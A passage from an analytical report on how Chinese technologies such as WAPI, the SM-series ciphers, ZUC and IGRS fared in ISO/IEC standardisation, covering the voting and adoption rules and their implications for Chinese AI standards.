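| IGRS | 14543-5-1 | February 2010 | Committee draft in SC 25 | Separate part | Unclear |
| TePA | 9798-3, amendment (reported) | 2010 (reported) | Amendment | One of several methods | Unclear |
| SM3 | 10118-3 | October 2018 | New edition | One of several hash functions | United States |
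| SM2 | 14888-3 | November 2018 | Draft amendment, then new edition | One of 14 mechanisms | United Kingdom |
| ZUC | 18033-4, Amendment 1 | August 2020 | Amendment | One of several stream ciphers | Canada, Denmark, United Kingdom |
| SM4 | 18033-3, Amendment 1 | June 2021 | Amendment | One of eight block ciphers | Canada |

#### The cryptographic algorithms

SM4 is the most telling case because it is WAPI's own encryption algorithm, formerly called SMS4. It is a block cipher that encrypts data 128 bits at a time, in 32 rounds, using a 128-bit key (ISO/IEC, 2021). In 2020, SC 27, the security subcommittee, circulated a draft amendment to add SM4 to the international standard for block ciphers. The standard already contained seven ciphers, including AES, which 802.11i uses. The amendment came out in June 2021, almost ten years after China withdrew WAPI.

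ZUC is a stream cipher, which produces a long run of key material and combines it with the message. It also entered through an amendment, a 12-page document dated 5 August (ISO/IEC, 2020). TC260, the Chinese cybersecurity committee, announced the result the following month and stressed its importance for China's commercial cryptography industry, according to DataGuidance's *TC260 announces encryption algorithm on stream ciphers released as international ISO/IEC standard* (2020).

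SM2 produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It began as a draft amendment to the 2016 edition of the signature standard. A new edition absorbed the amendment, and ISO/IEC list the amendment project as deleted on 12 November 2018. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 14888-3:2018* (2018), the new edition contains 14 signature mechanisms, two of them new: SM2 and a second Chinese scheme. The ISO catalogue also lists WAPI's first project as deleted, but nothing replaced that project.

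SM3 is a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. The 2018 edition of the hash standard includes SM3, and ISO/IEC (2018) lists that edition as confirmed in May 2024. A 2021 amendment to a separate encryption standard requires SM3 in some of its methods (ISO/IEC, 2021).

#### TePA and the company behind WAPI

The record is less clear for TePA, in which a device and an access point check each other's identity with help from a server they both trust. According to Chinese accounts, a 2010 amendment added TePA to ISO/IEC 9798-3, a standard for proving identity with digital signatures. If so, part of WAPI entered an International Standard while countries were still arguing over WAPI itself in SC 6.

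IWNCOMM, the company that developed WAPI, has had more success with other short-range radio technology. In March 2026 Xinhua reported a new ISO/IEC standard for testing the security of active RFID tags, the small battery-powered transmitters used to track goods. IWNCOMM and a related national research centre have now been the main contributors to eight ISO/IEC standards on RFID and similar technologies. That count comes from the WAPI industry alliance, which has an interest in promoting it, but it is easy to check against the published standards.

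#### IGRS

IGRS (Intelligent Grouping and Resource Sharing) is the only one of the six that resembles WAPI in scale. It is a complete protocol from a group of Chinese manufacturers led by Lenovo, and it lets computers, televisions and other home devices find each other and share files or services. The core protocol alone is 250 pages long. According to the foreword in ISO/IEC (2010), SC 25, the JTC 1 subcommittee for connecting IT equipment, prepared the document.

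IGRS also had an established competitor in UPnP, a protocol for much the same purpose that had become an International Standard in 2008. IGRS did not displace UPnP, and even lists the UPnP standard among the documents readers need to apply IGRS. ISO and IEC have also maintained IGRS, confirming the core protocol in 2015 and later publishing a further part, on remote management (ISO/IEC, 2020).

#### Adoption and use outside China

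Several countries have adopted the cryptographic standards, but this is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because a country can adopt a standard without deciding that it wants the Chinese algorithm in it. When the United Kingdom adopted the signature standard, it received SM2 together with 13 other mechanisms. The United States likewise received SM3 along with other algorithms when it adopted the hash standard, ISO/IEC (2018), in 2019.

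ZUC offers slightly better evidence, because countries could consider its amendment separately. CSA (2021) adopted it in Canada, and Danish Standards (2020) adopted it in Denmark as *DS/ISO/IEC 18033-4:2011/Amd 1:2020*. The British version is identical to the international one. However, national bodies routinely adopt many international documents. Outside ISO and IEC, ZUC is also one of the optional encryption algorithms in the 4G mobile standard, which makes it available to foreign operators but does not show that they use it.

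There is no good public evidence that the other five are used substantially outside China. Some use may go unnoticed, because catalogues record publication and adoption, not use, and nobody publishes worldwide figures on which algorithm a connection uses. The six cases show success in publication, with some formal adoption of the four algorithms.

### Adding an option and replacing a standard

The four algorithms were easier to accept than WAPI because they required very little of other countries. A company that relied on AES before June 2021 did not have to change anything. A government that distrusted SM4 could tell its agencies to choose another cipher from the same list. National bodies only had to decide whether SM4 was sound enough to be listed with AES, not whether it was better.

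The IEEE had told countries that WAPI and 802.11i were incompatible, so a vote for China's first WAPI proposal could look like a vote against equipment already in service. China's second proposal was less threatening because it left the existing standard in place, and it passed its ballot in 2010.

IGRS fits the same pattern. Like WAPI, it had a competitor with an International Standard, but IGRS and its competitor could coexist. Recognition seems to depend on whether other countries can keep what they already use. A technology can meet that condition without being one entry in a list.

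Each optional method added to a standard can still mean more engineering and testing for companies that sell worldwide, because two devices can communicate securely only if they support the same method. A country can also make an option compulsory. If China required SM4 in a product, foreign suppliers would have to support a cipher that their national bodies had accepted only as optional, and China could argue that it was following part of an International Standard.

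For AI standards, the distinction would favour some subjects over others. A collection of methods for testing large models can include a Chinese method alongside an American one, but a vocabulary is of little use if it defines the same term in two incompatible ways.

The evidence for this is thin. All six technologies are on the list because they succeeded, and the list omits Chinese proposals that failed quietly in committee, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The cases are also not independent. The four algorithms all went through SC 27 within three years, and a committee that had accepted one Chinese algorithm would have found the next easier to accept. If those four count as one case, there are roughly two successes, SC 27 and IGRS, to weigh against WAPI.

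Other differences could also explain the results. SM4 allows the closest comparison because WAPI used the same cipher. But by 2021 its design had been public for 15 years, SC 27 had handled the drafting, and China had far more experience of ISO and IEC. Any of these may have mattered as much as the modest form of the proposal. The six cases do rule out the explanation that WAPI was defeated because ISO and IEC will not accept any Chinese technology.

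## How a national standard enters ISO/IEC

SM4 and the other Chinese algorithms entered International Standards through drafts that SC 27 prepared. WAPI's first attempt used the other route, a vote on a finished text. Both routes still exist, but ISO and IEC replaced the procedure for finished texts in October 2026. The new procedure is quicker but harder to enter, and a proposer can no longer reverse a failed ballot by renegotiating the text.

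### Sending a finished text to a vote

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2006) issued a version of its Directives on 12 April 2006, five weeks after the WAPI ballot closed. Its lists of recent changes show no alteration to the fast-track steps or the voting thresholds, so WAPI probably faced the same rules. The fast track worked as follows:

1. Any P-member of JTC 1 could propose an existing standard from any source. So could an outside organisation with "category A" liaison status, the closest form of cooperation with a committee. The proposer decided whether the standard was suitable.
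2. The joint ISO/IEC office for information technology settled copyright questions and checked that the text did not evidently contradict another ISO/IEC standard.
3. National bodies had 30 days to review the text and report contradictions. The office and the JTC 1 secretariat had to resolve any such complaint before voting began.
4. All national bodies in ISO and IEC could then vote for five months. A country that disapproved had to give technical reasons and propose changes that would make the text acceptable.
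5. A "ballot resolution" meeting considered the comments and could amend the text. Countries that had voted against had a duty to send a representative.
6. If the amended text now had enough support, ISO and IEC published it. Otherwise the proposal failed and the procedure ended.

No other country had to promise experts or help with the drafting. The proposer of a complete new standard also did not need the relevant subcommittee's consent, but WAPI needed consent from SC 6 because it was an amendment to ISO/IEC 8802-11, which SC 6 was responsible for.

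The disadvantage of the fast track was that other countries could not change the text until they had voted on it. A country that would have accepted WAPI with a published algorithm, for example, could not vote yes on that condition. Under the rules, it was supposed to vote no and explain what it wanted changed. Some votes against a fast-track text could therefore be starting positions for negotiation, which is why the meeting after the ballot mattered.

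### Drafting in a committee

When a committee develops a standard, the work begins with a proposal. A national body can make the proposal itself, as can the committee's secretariat, another committee, a category A liaison organisation, the technical management board (which supervises the committees) and the chief executive.

The proposer nominates a project leader and should supply a first draft, or at least an outline. China can therefore use one of its national standards as the starting point, but unlike on the fast track, it must let other countries rewrite the text.

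The current edition of the Directives from ISO/IEC sets out these stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Time | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee | Up to 24 months | Everything; there may be no draft yet |
| Proposal | P-members, by vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Little; members accept or reject the project |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group, by consensus | Set by the committee | The whole text, but major changes need a two-thirds vote of the committee |
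| Committee draft | The chair, who judges whether P-members agree | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Technical content, in response to comments |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies, by vote | 12 weeks | Technical content, after the vote |
| Final draft | All national bodies, by vote | 6 weeks | Obvious editorial errors only |

Most bargaining takes place over the working and committee drafts. The committee must respond to every comment, and the chair looks for "consensus", meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard but cannot veto a draft. If consensus is in doubt, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough to move a revised draft forward. The chair can skip the committee draft if the experts already agree.

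If an enquiry vote fails, the committee can revise the draft and hold another vote, return it to an earlier stage, turn it into a technical specification or cancel the work. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes directly to publication.

JTC 1 used a somewhat different sequence in 2006. The last chance to comment was a ballot of at least four months on the final committee draft. A two-month vote for or against the finished text followed.

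#### The test for a new project

At least two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve a proposal for a new project, and enough of those countries must nominate experts to work on it. The minimum is four countries in a committee with up to 16 P-members and five in a larger one. SC 42 has more than 16 P-members, so if China votes for its own proposal and nominates an expert, at least four other countries must nominate experts too.

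A committee may set a higher minimum. It may also ask the technical management board for an exception if only a few members have the necessary knowledge. If a proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the proposer has two weeks to request a further four-week ballot to find more.

A country that votes against a project must explain why, or its vote does not count. The secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the explanation is good, so this requirement is easy to satisfy.

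The 2006 rules also required five participating countries, but votes were counted differently. A proposal that went to JTC 1 needed a majority of all JTC 1's P-members, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. In most cases the subcommittee was supposed to hold the ballot instead.

WAPI's second attempt shows why the number of participants can matter. In 2010, only five countries, including China, reportedly offered to work on the project. If the same minimum applied, one refusal would have blocked the project even though WAPI had won its vote.

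### The approval rule and the WAPI ballot

A draft International Standard has to pass two tests, whichever route it took:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour.
- No more than one-quarter of all the votes cast are negative.

Only P-members' votes count in the first test, while the second includes votes from all national bodies. Abstentions count in neither. When all the voters are P-members, the second test is stricter because it requires 75% in favour instead of 67%.

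These thresholds have not changed since 2006, but the wording on negative votes has. The 2006 rules called for technical reasons with a negative vote but listed only abstentions as excluded from the count. The current rules also exclude negative votes submitted without a technical comment. In its summary of the new edition, ISO (2026) calls this a clarification.

If a country's comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager must contact it within two weeks of the ballot closing, and the technical management board handles any disagreement. A government that opposed a Chinese AI standard for purely political reasons would now need a technical objection as well, but it would probably have little trouble finding one. The objections that the IEEE drafted for national bodies in 2006 included WAPI's certificate format, which was a technical matter.

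Gao reported 8 votes for WAPI out of 30, and 24 for 802.11i out of 31. If all the remaining countries voted against, the second test gives these results:

| | WAPI | 802.11i |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 8 | 24 |
| Against | 22 | 7 |
| Share against | 73% | 23% |
| Most votes against that the rule allows | 7 | 7 |
| Result | Failed by 15 votes | Passed |

WAPI needed at least 15 opponents to switch to yes, which would have produced 23 votes in favour and 7 against. With 14 switches, 8 of the 30 votes (27%) would still have been negative. The test for P-members could only have increased the number of switches needed, and nobody has published the breakdown needed to check it.

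Some of the 30 countries may have abstained, which would make the gap smaller. But with only eight votes in favour, WAPI could have passed with no more than two against, so 20 of the other 22 countries would have had to abstain. Then 80% of the votes counted would have been in favour, far above any reported figure.

The result for 802.11i was closer than its large majority suggests. On the figures in the table, it would have failed if one supporter had voted against it. If three countries abstained, as the press figures suggest, only four voted against, and 802.11i would still have passed if three supporters had switched sides. A little over a quarter of the voters can block a standard, even one with an established market.

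### How Office Open XML reversed a failed ballot

Office Open XML, the Microsoft format behind files such as .docx, shows that a failed fast-track ballot was not always final. Ecma International, an industry standards organisation, adopted the format in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1. The text was about 6,000 pages long. It failed its first ballot, which closed on 2 September 2007, and passed after countries had the chance to change their votes by 29 March 2008:

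| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

The format narrowly missed both targets in 2007. It received 17 of the 32 P-member votes, five short of the 22 it needed, and one negative vote too many in the overall count.

The ballot resolution procedure led to the reversal. National bodies had sent about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates, and Ecma answered with just over 1,000 proposed responses. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008. They discussed a minority of the responses individually and decided most of the others in a single round of voting. Among other changes, they separated features needed only for old documents from the rest of the standard. National bodies then had 30 days to reconsider their votes, and the number against fell from 18 to 10.

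It is hard to say how far the technical changes were responsible for the changed votes. Microsoft and its opponents both lobbied hard, and critics complained that five days was far too short for a text of that size. A country could have changed its vote because Ecma had met its objections, because of pressure at home, or both. In any case, the rules gave supporters a revised text to point to and time to win over countries that had voted no.

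WAPI had the same opportunity at the Prague meeting in June 2006, but it started much further behind. If its opposition had also fallen by eight votes, and all eight countries had switched to yes, 14 of the 30 would still have voted against.

China had also already made its easiest concession by publishing the encryption algorithm in January. The remaining complaint, that WAPI was incompatible with 802.11i, was much harder to settle by editing the text. The Chinese delegation probably gave up only a small chance of success when it walked out of the Prague meeting.

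### The adoption process since October 2026

The adoption process, set out in Annex F of the 2026 Directives, replaced both the fast track and a related JTC 1 procedure for specifications from industry consortia.

#### Whether China can still submit its own standard

China can still submit a national standard as a finished text. The text under the first heading of Annex F allows "any P-member" of the relevant committee to propose an existing document "from any source", and SAC is a P-member of SC 42. The annex's headings could be misread as ruling this out, because they mention proposals by committees, liaison organisations and "Recognized Submitters", but not by national bodies.

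The proposer must have the consent of the organisation that published the document. SAC would have no difficulty with a national standard, since it manages those itself, but it would need a Chinese industry association's permission to propose that association's standard.

An organisation can instead become a Recognized Submitter. It applies to the committee, which holds an eight-week ballot, and needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. The status lasts two years at first and can then be extended five years at a time. The organisation must normally submit its first document within six months.

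A Chinese AI consortium could seek recognition to submit standards itself, but there would be little point if SAC, China's national body, were willing to submit them on its behalf. The consortium would first have to win a vote on its recognition, and each document would then go through the same ballots as one from a national body.

#### The additional vote

The proposer confirms on a form that it has resolved copyright, trademark and patent issues, that someone will maintain the standard, and that the text does not conflict with existing International Standards. The committee then holds a four-week ballot on whether to begin the adoption process. If at least two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, the chair formally decides to start the enquiry vote.

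The enquiry vote lasts 12 weeks and uses the approval rule described above. Voting takes 16 weeks in total, compared with about six months for the fast track.

This preliminary vote is the main new obstacle. Under the fast track, China could put WAPI before every national body without first winning a vote of JTC 1's members. Now a proposal with as little support as WAPI had would almost certainly be rejected after four weeks. ISO describes the process as a way to fill "a recognized gap" in a committee's programme, so members can also reject a text because they are already working on the subject.

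O-members and countries outside the committee have no vote at this point, so a proposer cannot use their support to make up for weak support among voting members.

#### Changes after the vote

If the enquiry vote succeeds and no comments require immediate changes, ISO and IEC publish the text. If the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption process ends despite the successful vote. A committee can then develop the text, unless the organisation that wrote it asked at the start to rule this out.

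The same choice applies if the vote fails. The text can become an ordinary committee project if it has "sufficient support", which the annex does not define. The annex does not provide for a meeting like the one in Geneva, after which countries could change their votes and allow the failed ballot to pass. If Office Open XML had gone through the adoption process, it would have had to start again in committee after September 2007.

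SAC would therefore have to decide in advance how much control over the text to give up. Refusing committee development would keep the Chinese wording intact, but the whole proposal could fail over one necessary correction. If SAC allowed committee development, a narrowly defeated proposal could still be negotiated, but other countries' experts would be free to rewrite the standard.

The adoption process has one advantage over the old fast track, under which JTC 1 took over the maintenance of a standard once it was published. The original organisation can now maintain the standard itself and keeps the copyright in its own version. But each revision it proposes must go through adoption again. AI standards will probably need frequent updates, and China would have to win the same votes each time.

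### The 36-month limit

A project in committee development must now reach the final-draft stage within 36 months of entering the committee's work programme. It must also reach the enquiry stage six months before that deadline. If it misses either date, the chief executive's office cancels it automatically. The committee can request one extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard.

Earlier projects could choose their schedule. An undated ISO planner shows tracks of two, three and four years, and JTC 1 offered the same three in 2006. JTC 1 also required a subcommittee to act if a project had no committee draft after two years, or had not reached its final vote three years after the first committee draft. A slow project could therefore run for about five years before reaching the second deadline.

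The WAPI dispute lasted about seven years and four months in ISO and IEC, more than twice the new limit. But the limit applies to each project, and most of that time fell outside any approved project. Voting on the second proposal closed on 4 February 2010, and China withdrew it about 21 months later. Under the current rules, the deadlines without an extension would have been roughly:

- August 2012 for the enquiry draft
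- February 2013 for the final draft

WAPI would still have been active in November 2011, but short of time. The negotiators were still discussing comments on the proposal itself, and only nine months would have remained to write a working draft, deal with comments on it and reach the enquiry stage. The 2006 rules required the committee to address comments on a proposal and modify it if necessary. Under the 2026 edition, a project enters the work programme as soon as it passes its two tests, so a similar argument would use up drafting time.

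A fixed deadline helps opponents who can prolong a disagreement, because they can stop the project without the votes to cancel it. The proposer can reduce this risk by settling the main objections during the preliminary stage, which has its own 24-month limit and does not count towards the 36 months. With the extension, going from a preliminary item to a final draft can therefore take up to about six years, plus the time for the proposal vote.

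A country can propose the subject again after automatic cancellation. But the new proposal would need another two-thirds majority and another group of countries willing to provide experts, some of whom might not want to repeat the argument.

### What an appeal can change

A national body can appeal against a committee's decision within eight weeks. An appeal against a decision by SC 42 would go first to JTC 1, then to the technical management boards of ISO and IEC, and finally to their council boards, whose decision is final. A P-member can argue that the committee broke the rules, or that its action harmed international trade or a public interest such as safety.

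Appeals about ballots and drafts must also involve a question of principle or a text that could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. In 2006 they could instead involve a point that the committee had not known about during earlier discussions, but the current edition no longer includes this option.

China's appeals over WAPI did not fit these rules well. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* repeated a People's Daily report that BWIPS had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled ISO and its members. But the rules allowed appeals against actions by JTC 1 or a subcommittee, and most of China's accusations concerned the IEEE. The rules also let national bodies and liaison organisations send each other comments during a ballot, outside the official document system, so proof of lobbying would not have been enough. China needed to show that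 the committee itself had acted improperly, or that the deception was serious enough to raise a question of principle.

An appeal is more useful against a procedural decision. If SC 42 approved adopting a Chinese document by a two-thirds majority and the chair then refused to start the enquiry vote, China could challenge that refusal. It could also object if officials wrongly discarded votes or ignored comments. A successful appeal might lead the committee to repeat a step, but the appeal rules do not provide for changing votes against a standard into votes for it.

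An appeal does not normally stop the work either. The 2006 rules let a project continue during an appeal, but the current rules allow this only until the end of the final vote. In 2008, Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of Office Open XML. The ISO and IEC management boards decided in August not to take the appeals further, and the standard came out in November, nearly eight months after the vote.

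## Conflict with a standard already in use

China could correct many faults in WAPI's text, but 802.11i already did the same job and was spreading with new Wi-Fi devices. Some Chinese AI standards also compete with standards already in use. Others describe ways to manage or test AI, where a second standard causes much less trouble.

### How WAPI worked

A secure wireless network has to check who is connecting and then keep the traffic private. The WAPI draft that ISO circulated in 2005 had a part for each task, WAI for authentication and WPI for privacy. Authentication involved the user's device, the access point it connected to, and a server that both trusted. The device and the access point each held a certificate, a file that links an identity to a public key and carries the issuer's signature.

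A connection went through these steps:

1. The access point sent the device a message to start authentication.
2. The device replied with its certificate.
3. The access point forwarded both certificates to the server.
4. The server checked them and returned the results.
5. The access point passed the results to the device, which could then tell whether the access point was genuine.

During this exchange the device and the access point also agreed on a shared "base key". They then used three more messages to derive a session key with four parts from it. One part encrypted the data, another detected tampering, and the other two protected later messages about keys. A network without a server could derive the base key from a preshared key, which works much like a Wi-Fi password.

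WPI then encrypted the traffic with a block cipher. The draft left the choice of cipher to national regulations, and an annex covered SMS4, the algorithm used in China. SMS4 was still secret when the ballot opened.

802.11i also used a device, an access point and often a server, but it divided the work differently. The device and the server authenticated each other using EAP, a family of sign-in methods from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The access point had its own trusted link to the server. The device and the access point then set up their keys in a "four-way handshake", which also let the device confirm that the server had authorised the access point. *On IEEE 802.11* (2013) notes that 802.11i used the AES cipher, while WEP and the interim method WPA had used the older RC4.

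| | WAPI, 2005 draft | 802.11i |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Certificates or a preshared key | Any suitable EAP method or a preshared key |
| Role of the server | Checks both certificates | Authenticates the device and vouches for the access point |
| Session key agreement | Three messages | Four messages |
| Cipher | Set by national rules; SMS4 in China | AES |
| Older WEP equipment | No longer covered | Still covered, with an upgrade path |

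China argued that a system like 802.11i could not authenticate the device, access point and server to one another. IEEE 802 replied in 2010 that the handshake did this indirectly, and that a WAPI device also depended on the server to approve the access point. The larger difference was practical, because WAPI's main method needed a certificate in every device, while 802.11i let a company keep its existing staff login system and a mobile operator use SIM cards.

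Gao calls WAPI more advanced than AES because AES is symmetric, meaning that it uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. But WAPI encrypted traffic with SMS4, which is also a symmetric cipher. It used public-key cryptography for a different task, establishing identity.

### The objections and China's replies

Most of the detailed objections came from the IEEE, and national bodies repeated many of them. *JTC1 SC6 Ad Hoc Meeting Interim Minutes January 2006* (Turner, 2006) recorded as a "positive note" that many of these bodies had borrowed the IEEE's text when they reported contradictions before the ballot. China answered those reports in December 2005 with a ten-point letter of about 110 pages.

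#### The undisclosed cipher

Engineers from Intel, Broadcom and other companies reviewed the Chinese text in February 2005. Chaplin, Qi and colleagues (2005) argued in *Comments on WAPI* that the text was incomplete because manufacturers could not build a working product without the encryption algorithm. They also doubted that the algorithm would stay secret, since protecting a consumer product against reverse engineering was too expensive.

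IEEE 802.11 added that WAPI did not require any public cipher. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the standard and still produce equipment that did not work together. The working group suggested that China disclose SMS4 and make it compulsory, or choose another cipher, and in either case allow time for outside review.

IEEE engineers took a straw poll on whether to call the algorithm "undisclosed" or "secret", and "undisclosed" won by 11 to 3, with two abstentions (Sood and Eastlake, 2005, *IEEE 802.11 Ad Hoc on JTC1/SC6 Meeting Minutes*).

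China ended the secrecy by publishing SMS4 in January 2006, but this left little time to study the cipher before the ballot closed in March. *Chinese WAPI protocol?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list that June, complained that experts had given SMS4 little or no scrutiny, and far less than AES. Only more time for study could answer this objection, and SC 27 accepted the same cipher, under the name SM4, 15 years later.

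#### Closed development and an unfinished text

In its letter to national bodies, IEEE 802.11 described WAPI as the product of a process "driven by a single company and open only to Chinese citizens". It contrasted this with the more than 500 engineers who had contributed to 802.11i. The complaint that the process excluded foreigners was harder to answer than the complaint that a single company drove it. The latter was at best a simplification, because IWNCOMM developed the technology but BWIPS, a larger group, drafted the standard.

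The IEEE also considered the text immature. China had added protection for broadcast traffic in July 2004. In August 2005, two months before the ballot opened, it changed how WAPI protected packets and added a way for devices to negotiate their security settings. According to IEEE 802.11, China told national bodies that WAPI was mature and that the changes were minor. The IEEE's list of comments ran to more than 50 pages, and it did not believe one meeting could resolve them.

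Chaplin and colleagues had found serious flaws in the 2004 text. In networks without an access point, for example, all devices used the same key and began counting their packets from the same number. Two devices could then encrypt different messages with the same key stream, which is dangerous because an eavesdropper can compare the results. WEP had a similar weakness. China's revision of August 2005 may have removed some of these flaws, so the flaws are better evidence of haste than of defects in the draft that countries voted on.

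#### Incompatibility and the weakness of WEP

WAPI's draft removed WEP from the international wireless standard. China had a good reason, because everyone agreed WEP was insecure. According to Gao, it used weak 40-bit encryption and all users of a network shared one key.

More than 200 million WEP devices already conformed to the standard, and many could not be upgraded to either of the new methods. WAPI would have made all of them non-conformant at once. China replied that supporting WEP would compromise security, damage the prestige of ISO and IEC, and make countries less willing to adopt the standard. IEEE 802.11 answered that the standard already allowed networks with no security at all, and that a country could ban WEP in its own territory. 802.11i kept WEP but discouraged its use, and offered a temporary method called TKIP for old equipment.

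China was right about WEP, and its criticism of TKIP had some merit. IEEE 802 (2009) said it had designed TKIP in 2003 to last only five years, and that the newer 802.11n standard already prohibited it. But the mandatory part of 802.11i used neither method. In November 2005, Sood and Eastlake noted that Chinese experts were "zeroing in on WEP and TKIP" and that the IEEE needed a way to redirect the argument.

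WAPI was also incompatible with improvements that the IEEE was still developing, including faster data rates and quicker roaming between access points. Another concern was that if each country chose its own cipher, a laptop from one country might not connect securely in another.

#### Duplication

IEEE 802.11 told national bodies that two international standards on the same subject would go against the goals of ISO and the WTO. The China National Body replied in 2008 that ISO and IEC often included alternative solutions in their standards, and that the wireless standard itself already had two optional security mechanisms. The later acceptance of the Chinese ciphers supports China's point about alternative solutions.

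However, China could have offered an alternative without writing a whole new security system. Chaplin and colleagues pointed out that a country could add its own authentication method and cipher to 802.11i without breaking compatibility with foreign equipment. It would not need the consent of the IEEE's working group. In 2010 IEEE 802 again said that WAI could have been a plug-in to the 802.11 framework.

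IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2005) suggested that the two drafts could be harmonised by replacing the entire content of WAPI's draft with 802.11i, then making whatever changes were needed to enable WAPI. This would have preserved much of WAPI's function but little of its independence, because manufacturers would have continued to build 802.11i and WAPI would have become an option within that competing standard.

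Even as an option, WAPI would have faced the IEEE's objection that certificates and authentication belonged to other committees. China replied that WAPI required the international X.509 certificate format and that its own format was optional. The IEEE answered that even an optional format was outside the scope of a wireless standard.

### Why the installed base mattered

Some products become more useful as more people use compatible ones. Economists call this a network effect, or network externality. A laptop with Wi-Fi is valuable largely because homes, offices and airports have Wi-Fi access points, and their owners install them because visitors have suitable laptops. A new standard starts without compatible laptops or access points, so buyers may reject it even if it is technically better. Gao argues that developing countries are at a particular disadvantage because companies from richer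 countries usually own the established standards.

Western standards have failed for the same reason. The IEEE's 802.11a was about five times as fast as 802.11b but used a different frequency band, so it did not work with existing 802.11b equipment. Gao blames this incompatibility for its failure. The later 802.11g was as fast as 802.11a and used the same band as 802.11b.

In January 2006, the IEEE said that WAPI would make more than 200 million WEP devices non-conformant. In its letter to national bodies that month, it also gave a figure of more than 200 million, but for devices capable of using 802.11i. In the same letter, the IEEE put new wireless deployments at more than 275,000 a day, up from about 50,000 before it approved 802.11i in June 2004.

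The second figure probably includes older devices that could run 802.11i after an upgrade. Even if manufacturers had shipped 275,000 devices a day for the roughly 570 days since the approval, the total would have been only 157 million. The IEEE may therefore have overstated how many people were using 802.11i, but the gap with WAPI was still enormous. The IEEE knew of no commercial deployment of the version in the ballot, and said that foreign companies had tried and failed for two years to buy a WAPI device.

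The gap between Wi-Fi and WAPI widened while WAPI waited for approval. By March 2009 there were more than a billion Wi-Fi devices, and the total was growing by over 400 million a year (IEEE 802.11 Working Group, 2009). National bodies therefore had more equipment to protect with each year of delay.

### Interoperability standards and process standards

WAPI is an interoperability standard, which means it specifies how separate products work together. A device that supports only WAPI cannot join a network that supports only 802.11i. Rival interoperability standards tend to split a market, unless manufacturers support both or someone builds a bridge between them.

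A process standard describes how an organisation should do something, such as identify risks before releasing an AI system, and a test standard describes how to measure something, such as a model's accuracy. A company can follow two such standards at once. It may have to do extra work or pay for two certificates, but its products still work with everyone else's.

Interoperability and process standards differ in the problems a rival standard causes, but that difference is not enough to predict the result of a ballot. IGRS, an interoperability standard, was published despite an established rival, and national bodies can reject a process standard as unnecessary.

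China's AI standards fall on both sides of the line:

| Subject | Chinese example | Type | Effect of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Vocabulary standards | Common language | Confusion if definitions differ |
| Risk management | GB/T 46347 | Process | Extra assessments |
| Model evaluation | GB/T 45288, part 2 | Test | Scores that are hard to compare |
| Data quality | Guidance for embodied AI | Process and test | Extra checks; data formats may conflict |
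| Device grading | GB/Z 177 | Test | Two grades for one product |
| Chip interfaces | Compiler and communications library | Interoperability | Split software market |
| Agent interconnection | GB/Z 185 | Interoperability | Agents that cannot communicate directly |

#### Standards that can coexist

Terminology fits neither type well, though rival definitions would cause trouble in laws and contracts. SC 42 published an AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022, so China would do better to propose changes to it than to submit a replacement.

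Risk management is a much easier case. GB/T 46347 grades how well an organisation manages AI risks in six areas, from planning to review. It draws on the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894, but China did not adopt that document in identical or modified form. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) predicts that the standard will overlap considerably with the work European companies already do to comply with the EU's AI Act. One internal risk process could therefore serve both purposes.

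A planned Chinese standard on generative AI risks diverges from a Chinese-led SC 42 document on the same subject, even though its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, contribute to both. According to SESEC, they borrowed the international document's framework but told a meeting in December 2025 that its technical provisions were unlikely to suit China directly. Most of the Chinese experts supported the plan, and many wanted to publish the national version first. Such differences are inconvenient for multinational companies, but they do not stop a Chinese model from working with foreign software.

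Rival standards for model evaluation cause problems mostly by making results hard to compare. If a Chinese test and an American test measure reasoning with different questions, a developer can run both, but a buyer cannot tell whether 80% on one is better than 75% on the other.

Data quality is similar, except that China's planned evaluation system for embodied AI (robots and other AI with a physical body) covers the format of data as well as its quality. Two quality checks can coexist, but software written for one format may not be able to read another.

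Device grading is probably the least likely to cause a technical conflict. According to GMT8 Press' *The release of artificial intelligence terminal intelligence grading standards*, GB/Z 177 has two general parts and, so far, seven for particular products, including phones, televisions, glasses and headphones. Headphones with a Chinese intelligence grade can still play music from a foreign phone. It is harder to say whether other countries want such grades.

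#### Chip interfaces

A standard interface between AI software and chips can let one program run on chips from several manufacturers. In April 2026 two of the mirror committee's working groups reviewed ten drafts on chips and computing. The drafts included a compiler specification, a common library for communication between processors, and a method for training one model on accelerators from different vendors.

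These are interoperability standards, and they have a strong competitor in CUDA, a programming platform owned by the American chip company Nvidia. CUDA is not an International Standard, so a Chinese proposal would not contradict an ISO or IEC text as WAPI did. But developers have written a lot of software for CUDA, which creates the same kind of network effect.

Chinese manufacturers have not agreed among themselves either. SESEC reports "overwhelmingly negative feedback" on a draft for a unified programming model, because its requirements exceeded what many major chip producers could do. Seven of the ten drafts are only GB/Z guidance, a sign that the technology is still changing quickly. An international proposal would be premature until Chinese companies have products that follow these documents.

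### The agent interconnection series

Standards for AI agents are the closest parallel to WAPI. An agent is an AI system that can plan and act with some independence, and it often needs help from other agents. An agent that books travel might have to find a hotel's agent, check that it represents the hotel, agree on a room and use a payment tool. Agents from different companies can do this only if they follow compatible rules.

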